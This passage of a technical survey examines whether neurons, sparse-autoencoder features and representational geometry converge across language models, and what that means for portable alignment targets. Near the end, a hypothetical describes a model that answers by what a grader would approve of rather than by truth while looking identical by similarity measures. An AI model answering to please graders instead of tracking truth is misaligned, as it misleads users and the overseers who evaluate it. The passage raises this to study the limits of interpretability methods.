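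The neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had their own universal neuron. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, to plurals, or to places in Japan. A neuron with a close counterpart in one of the other versions usually had one in all of them. The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons stay much the same from one training checkpoint to the next, particularly in deeper layers.

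The same kind of neuron can appear at a predictable depth across models even when most individual neurons have no counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues found that five versions of GPT2-medium closely followed the same pattern. In the second half of the model, neurons that raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, became increasingly common. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set became more common instead.

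### The case for readable neurons

The low numbers fitted a common view that single neurons mean little because each one mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view rests on misread evidence, some of it from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata had co-written. According to the paper, the later layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because the architecture was flawed and the interpretability tools were weak. In a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

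Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how strictly one defines a single job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

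Part of the earlier confusion may come from looking only at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the hidden state in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

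These findings make neurons more attractive as parts of a target, but they concern whether neurons are readable, not whether the same ones recur in other models. Cammarata reports similar proportions of readable neurons in other models, some with trillions of parameters. Yet two models could both consist of readable neurons and still divide concepts among them differently, as Cammarata's image models suggest. These models spanned a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Both contain the concept of a car, but the small model's neuron has no single counterpart in the large one.

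A target that lists neurons would also have to list more of them in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

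The numbers from GPT-2 may be low partly because the test was strict. Gurnee and colleagues correlated activations over all tokens, including weak activations, which seem to have little effect on a model's predictions. Two neurons that agreed on every strong activation could still fail the test because their weak ones differed. Repeating the seed experiment on a modern model, counting only strong activations, would show how much this matters.

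Features are easier to compare between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, because each neuron keeps its position in the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Interpretable neurons also help when comparing separately trained models, because a researcher can search each model for neurons that fit a description such as "active on places in Japan".

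### How sparse autoencoders produce features

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of activations from one place in the model, turns it into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the strength of one feature. The matching row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that it contributes. Training minimises

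$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A popular version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$. Many dictionaries can do well on this objective, and the autoencoder's own random starting weights influence which one it learns.

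The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries means pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They paired the features once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

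Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random seed, shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Both dictionaries describe the same copy of Llama 3 8B, so the mismatch between them must come from the autoencoders. The 30% overlap is therefore not evidence that language models fail to converge on the same features. But if dictionaries from two different models also shared 30% of their features, the autoencoders alone could account for the mismatch. A comparison between models therefore needs a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model.

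Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. The second autoencoder evidently handled the citations in some other way. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

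### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Two autoencoders can learn dictionaries with no matching features and still represent the same information. Suppose some information in a model varies within a plane. One autoencoder has features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can represent any point in the plane as a sum of non-negative amounts of its features. For example, the first autoencoder represents a step of length 1 at 0° with one feature, while the second adds equal amounts of its features at 60° and 300°. The nearest features in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is below the usual cut-off for a match.

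Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the dependence on seeds is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

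This suggests much more overlap than the 30% figure, but the studies used different models and matching rules. The dictionaries for Llama 3 8B were also eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of both kinds, taking four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put those activations back into the model. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Descriptions of 38.9% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

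As a group, though, the unstable features pointed into much the same part of the space in every run. To see whether a shared subspace could produce this pattern, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

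The subspace in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even two random subspaces of that size overlap considerably. The subspace is also shared by all the unstable features rather than defined by a particular concept. The result is good evidence that autoencoders respond to real structure in the model, but it doesn't identify a small subspace for truth that an alignment target could specify. The researchers also say their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

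Whether a feature reappears across seeds is a useful check on whether it reflects anything a model has learned. When researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the feature.

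### Making dictionaries more consistent

The amount of agreement depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same GPT-2 layer. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
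| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained at several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most accurate design here was the least consistent, but this trade-off isn't inevitable. The researchers pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear and trained it briefly. The new dictionary was nearly as accurate as an ordinary TopK dictionary. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

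Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler change. They added a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W_{enc}\|^2 + \|W_{dec}\|^2\right).$$

In the main experiments on Pythia-70M, the decoder vectors had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. With the penalty, the share of *live* features (those that had not collapsed during training) found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering along the features shifted the text toward the expected concept in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%.

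But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the pair of autoencoders used for steering. At the reported rates, that pair would have roughly 600 shared features with the penalty and at most about 330 without it, so the penalty raised the number of shared features much less than it raised the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from arriving at a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary autoencoder with 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they didn't test this.

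Their starting point of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with similarly strict matching on another small Pythia model. Because the result depends so much on how the autoencoders are trained, the percentage of features two models share means little without the autoencoders' settings.

### Matching features between models

Comparing two models adds a further difficulty, because their hidden states use different coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal*, by an independent researcher, compares transformers of the same architecture that learn the same task from different seeds. It reports that their hidden states are related by a rotation statistically indistinguishable from a random one. The author asks readers to scrutinise that claim in particular. If it holds, a low cosine similarity between a feature in one model and a feature in the other isn't evidence that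 the features differ, unless someone has first found the rotation and corrected for it. Cosine similarity is undefined when the two models' hidden states have different numbers of dimensions.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features across models by when they are active instead of by the directions that represent them. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

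They then asked whether the paired features relate to one another in similar ways in both models. One test measures the distance between every two features in the first model, does the same for their partners in the second, and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating either set of features doesn't change the distances within it, so it doesn't affect the score. Another test finds the linear combinations that best align the main directions of the two sets of features. For both tests, the researchers compared the score with scores from random pairings of the same features.

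The paired features scored much higher than random pairings, especially in the middle layers, and so did groups of features about one subject, such as emotions. The comparisons included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, two generations of Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are pairs of closely related models.

The score also depends on which pairs the researchers kept. They discarded pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and they required the two features to share a keyword among their top five tokens. In the main analysis they also dropped cases in which several features had the same partner. These filters are sensible ways to remove bad matches, but they limit the result to features that already have a recognisable counterpart. The similarity scores don't measure what share of each dictionary those features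 make up.

Different models may share relations between features even when they don't share the individual features. Lan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. An alignment target could refer to the plane that contains the circle without depending on how an autoencoder divided that plane into features.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary on several models at once, which avoids the need for matching. This produces a common list of concepts for the models. But the training constrains the models to share the dictionary, so the existence of a shared dictionary is not independent evidence that they converged.

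### The same concepts at different depths

Researchers can also start from a list of concepts and look for where each model handles them. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) did this for programming languages, taking the concepts from their grammars. It covered 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports, in two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B.

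For each concept, Wilam wrote many prompts that use it in its proper role and varied everything else about them. The neurons active in all of these prompts form a set $A$. A second batch of prompts contained the same keyword outside its role, for example the word "for" in a comment or a string, and gave a set $B$. The *concept fraction*

$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

is the share of neurons in $A$ that respond to the construct and not just to the word.

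The concepts with high fractions were largely the same in both models. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the signal specific to the concept was cleanest at different depths, at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. A probe fixed at layer 18 because it worked well in Qwen would be well past the layers with the cleanest signal in DeepSeek.

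Wilam concludes that universality holds for content but not for how the computation is organised. The second claim is better supported, at least for these models. Agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence of shared content, because the fraction depends partly on the language itself. Wilam notes that it is lower for keywords whose surface form is ambiguous, and the same keywords are ambiguous for both models. The agreement also has exceptions. In Qwen, Python keywords such as "import" and "break" had an average fraction of 0.314, compared with 0.090 for constructs such as loops. In DeepSeek, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.144 and 0.151.

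Depth varies much less between models that differ only in their random seed. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's closest match in a GPT-2 model trained from a different seed tended to be at a similar depth. The two code models differ in training data and architecture as well as seed, and comparing only two models can't show which of these differences changed the depth of the concepts.

### Features, subspaces and concepts as targets

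Suppose a researcher finds that feature 4,071 of some dictionary tracks whether a claim is true, and a target requires this feature to drive the answer about Sydney. The requirement is usable as long as the developers keep the same model and the researcher keeps the same dictionary, even if another autoencoder would not have found the feature. If someone trains a new dictionary, the feature may be missing from it even though the model hasn't changed. Before relying on the feature, the researcher should at least check that it reappears across several autoencoder seeds.

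Naming a subspace is safer within one model, but the subspace has to be small and specific, because requiring the answer to depend on one that covers 60% of a layer would exclude very little. The researcher would also have to find the same subspace again in a separately trained model.

A target that has to carry over to other models is therefore best stated in terms of the concept. To apply it to a new model, the researcher would keep the labelled statements and repeat the probing and interventions layer by layer. The layer number from the first model is at most a hint about where to start.

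A new model may not represent a concept we can name, and a search for that concept may find a different feature. For example, a direction that represents "true" only in sentences without a "not" would pass a test that includes no negated sentences. The evidence that features recur across models is also strongest for words, letters and grammatical constructs, which are easy to identify from the text alone. Truth is harder to identify this way, because two statements can share almost all their words and differ in whether they are true.

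## Whether the geometry of representations converges as models grow

The *geometry* of a model's representations is the set of distances and angles between its representations of many inputs. Two models can have similar geometries even if none of their neurons or dictionary features match. For example, both might represent "Paris" as closer to "Rome" than to "banana". That ordering doesn't depend on how each model's neurons are numbered or how its hidden states are rotated. If geometries became alike as models grew, an alignment target stated over distances or angles might carry over even between model families.

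### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, as models grow, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows of one world, and better models recover more of that world. The natural abstraction hypothesis is similar but concerns concepts rather than distances between representations.

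"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models. Those that solved more of 19 test tasks represented images in more similar ways, while the weaker models' representations varied. It then compared language models given Wikipedia captions with vision models given the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

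Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for one that does few. If there is a best representation, a larger model can come closer to it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which may keep large models from using their spare capacity on complicated solutions that other models don't share.

They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, its representations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ satisfy

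$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If images and text both recorded every event without loss, the ratio would be the same for both, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same inner products. Real captions leave most of an image out, and some sentences, such as a statement of belief in free speech, have no obvious picture. Consistent with this, more detailed captions produced closer agreement with vision models.

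Outside the idealised case, good performance may not be enough to produce convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a linear network that can reach perfectly aligned representations, but most of its equally good solutions are not aligned, so the outcome depends on which solution training reaches. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with linear autoencoders, which compress data and rebuild it. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances at any sample size. With weight decay, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples on. Image classifiers were less sensitive to weight decay. When trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without it.

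### Two measures of similarity

Hidden states from two models may differ in length, so researchers compare them indirectly. They run both models on the same $n$ inputs and compute, for each model, a table of inner products between every two inputs. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two tables as a whole. After shifting each model's representations so that their average is zero, let $\bar K_{ij}$ be the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model and $\bar L_{ij}$ the inner product in the other. Then

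$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN) looks only at the inputs closest to each input. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to $i$ in model A, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|.$$

Both measures reach 1 for identical representations. Suppose three models each represent six words, using a single number per word. The CKA between two models is then the squared correlation between their numbers.

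| Model | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear | CKA with A | mKNN with A ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.26 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Every item in model B has the same nearest neighbours as in model A, but the vehicles and the fruit have swapped places. Model C keeps A's overall order but splits up the natural pairs, so that "dog" is closest to "car". C is much more similar to A than B is when measured by CKA, and much less similar when measured by mKNN.

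Huh and colleagues relied on mKNN because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, with $k=10$ and 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the two models shared fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours on average. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would share about $10/1023$ of their neighbours, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

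### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) argues that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA between two unrelated sets of representations rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. But chance agreement under mKNN is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the number of dimensions.

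The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 40-layer models offer 1,600 comparisons and two 20-layer models offer 400, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if every score is due to chance.

To correct for both, the researchers measure how much similarity remains when the inputs no longer correspond. They keep one model's representations as they are and shuffle the other's, so that each image is paired with a random caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the layer comparisons and record the highest score. After repeating this many times, they take a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $T$ is the real highest score, the calibrated score is

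$$\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A calibrated score of 0 means that the similarity is no higher than shuffling could plausibly produce, and identical representations still score 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using Huh and colleagues' data. For each measure, they tested how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. Video models showed the same contrast.

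Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore agreed increasingly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. It is consistent with most of Huh and colleagues' evidence, which came from mKNN, but not with their larger claim that models converge on one representation.

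### How calibration can hide a trend

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the trend in CKA may have disappeared because of the way the calibration treats layers. They showed that the average CKA after shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(\bar K)\,\mathrm{PR}(\bar L)}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(\bar K)=\frac{\left(\sum_i \bar K_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}.$$

$\mathrm{PR}$, the effective number of dimensions that a layer's representations occupy, varies between layers. The threshold for the highest score therefore tends to follow the pair of layers with the most chance similarity, which may not be the pair that produces the real highest score.

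Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.10, while a large model's best layer scores 0.35 against a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13. After calibration, the large model scores lower than the small one, possibly because a layer other than its best-scoring one raised its threshold.

The researchers checked this in four families of language models. The table shows how consistently CKA with vision models rose with model size, on a scale from −1 (a consistent fall) to 1 (a consistent rise).

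| Family | Highest layer score, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where raw similarity grew faster than the threshold. The researchers then fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and calibrated CKA there. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

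This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. So a routine preprocessing choice can reverse even the neighbour result, which both sides accept, at least in one model family at one depth.

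### What the models agree on

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of *which* inputs are related with global measures of *how strongly* they are related, so the measures differed in two ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two differences. Its global counterpart to mKNN uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models' trees share, regardless of length.

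The overlap grew with model ability even after calibration. The researchers then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on its normalised lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ in the two models:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance. As they tightened it, the trend flattened at both the local and global scales. They concluded that models converge, both locally and globally, on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them. However, the stricter settings tolerate very little difference. At $\tau=0.01$, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001.

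The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-word example, the trees of models A and B share three of their five links (cat–dog, car–truck and apple–pear). All three are nearest-neighbour links, and the two trees connect the pairs differently. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links in real vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

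Agreement on neighbours also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with collections of up to 15 million images. In a larger collection, an input's nearest neighbour is closer to it in both models, but is often no longer the same one. For example, a vision model and a language model may both place a photograph of a terrier among other dogs, but with a different dog nearest to it in each. Shi and colleagues saw a similar drop when they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384. With $k=10$, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of the drop to scale, since the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer to the original than the ten nearest of 256. Chance agreement fell even faster, so the score rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

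In the same test, agreement between Pythia models that differed only in random seed barely changed with the number of images. Retraining with a new seed therefore seems to preserve fine distinctions that switching from text to images does not.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances. They model the representation of an input $x$ as

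$$f(x)=A\,(z(x)\odot m(x))+\text{noise}.$$

The list $z(x)$ records which attributes the input has and is the same for every model. Each model has its own directions for the attributes, which are the columns of $A$, and its own strengths $m(x)$, which multiply the attributes one by one. Two inputs that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but the exact distances depend on the strengths.

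Two of their findings fit this account. Sparse-autoencoder features often gave higher similarity between models than the original representations did. This doesn't require individual features to match, because the comparison is again between similarities of inputs. Models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as they would if more training data reduced noise. If that holds for concepts in general, a target about a concept that is rare in the training text would be harder to carry over than one about a common concept.

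### Every measure ignores some differences

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anyone making a claim about representations must specify which transformations leave the representation unchanged for the purposes of that claim. The common measures differ in which transformations they ignore.

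| Measure | Transformations it ignores |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (finds the combinations of coordinates that correlate most) | Shifts and any invertible linear map |
| CKA, nearest neighbours | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Procrustes distance (rotates one set of points onto the other and measures the remaining gap) | Shifts and rotations |

Comparing nearest neighbours also fails to detect any distortion that changes the distances between inputs but keeps each input's neighbours in the same order of closeness. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise attributes conflicting results to the measures' different assumptions.

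The claim that two models have the same representation means little if it ignores too many differences between them. For example, if 1,024 captions are compared in models whose hidden states have far more than 1,024 dimensions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, and the captions' hidden states are linearly independent, a linear map can send them exactly to any other 1,024 vectors, including random ones. Finding such a map between two models is therefore not evidence that their representations are similar. To test for similarity, researchers have to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. At the other extreme, if "the same" means equal distances between representations, models with different widths, tokenizers and objectives will almost never qualify.

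The architecture also limits which geometric comparisons are meaningful. An attention head compares a *query* vector with *key* vectors by inner products. In ordinary attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the keys by $(\Lambda^{-1})^\top$ leaves every inner product, and so the model's output, unchanged, but it can change the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles depend on how the weights are written rather than on what the model computes. Many recent models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the choice of $\Lambda$ but still leaves some freedom. An alignment target stated over angles between keys could therefore fail in a rewritten copy of the model that gives identical answers.

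### Shared representations and shared reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For most comparisons, they used the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, computed CKA on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and averaged it over all pairs of models.

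Networks with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The researchers also split each model's layers at a "decision" point and found a similarity of 0.875 before it and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models share a way of encoding their input but not of reasoning about it.

The result for untrained networks seriously weakens the case for treating a high score as evidence of shared learning. Chance similarity in wide networks can't fully explain it, because untrained networks also score higher than trained ones on mKNN (0.592 versus 0.435), where the chance level is only around 0.01. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't remove the effect either. Two untrained networks given the same text arrange it similarly, since prompts with many words in common get similar hidden states even under random weights. Shuffling tests whether two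 sets of representations are related at all, whereas the untrained baseline shows how much of that relationship requires no learning. The problem is probably smaller when one model is given captions and the other images, because the raw inputs have little in common.

The evidence about the decision point is weaker. Usama and Chang placed it at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Information about correctness becomes readable at that layer, but the model may settle on its answer at a different one. They also report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. The last layers also prepare a prediction over each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if the models reasoned the same way.

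Usama and Chang also found more similarity on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). They take this as a sign that models agree most where reasoning fails. The pattern was clear in science and truthfulness, negligible in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest, after the fact, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They did not calibrate CKA against shuffled inputs, and if the representations of hard and easy problems differ in their effective number of dimensions, chance similarity differs too.

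A final experiment tested whether information shared between models affects their answers. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct reached 66% accuracy on other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%, so the shared signal is weak. Removing it changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on which problems the researchers included. But a model can solve a problem without predicting whether it will succeed, so this result provides little evidence about the information it does use.

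None of these tests compares the steps two models take to reach an answer. The study gives good reason to doubt that a high CKA indicates shared reasoning, but it does not show that the models reason differently.

### Why shared geometry is weaker than a shared mechanism

Two models can have identical representational geometry even if one answers based on what is true and the other based on what a grader would approve of. Suppose that at some layer both models represent every statement by the same two numbers, one for truth and one for approval. CKA and mKNN between the models are both 1 at that layer, but an alignment target that requires answers to depend on the truth number holds only in the first model.

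Later layers, where the answers form, would differ only on statements that graders get wrong. A comparison that left those statements out could find perfect similarity at every layer. Similarity is always measured on a particular set of inputs, and for this target the informative inputs are those where truth and approval differ.

Networks can also compute the same function with different representational geometry. If a network stretches one coordinate of a layer tenfold and the next layer divides it by ten, the output stays the same, but CKA and the nearest neighbours can change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed analytically that two-layer linear networks can be similar in representation without being similar in function, and vice versa. They also found that networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have to use representations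 suited to the task. If ordinary training favours such robust networks, their representations may be more alike than their outputs alone would require.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It counts two representations as similar only if they match in everything needed to reconstruct the input, so someone could extract the same answers from both. This does not contradict the first half of the result above, because the guarantee covers what is available in a representation, while the two models in the example differ in what their own later layers take from it.

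Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state is active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light, its correlations alone don't settle whether it represents a dog or something that looks like one. They argue that the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state. Similarly, a direction that separates true statements from false ones might represent truth or general agreement, and finding the same geometry in a second model doesn't settle which. Researchers still have to change the representation in the second model and see whether its answers change accordingly. Similar geometry can help them run this test, for instance if a rotation that matches the two models also carries a steering direction from one to the other.

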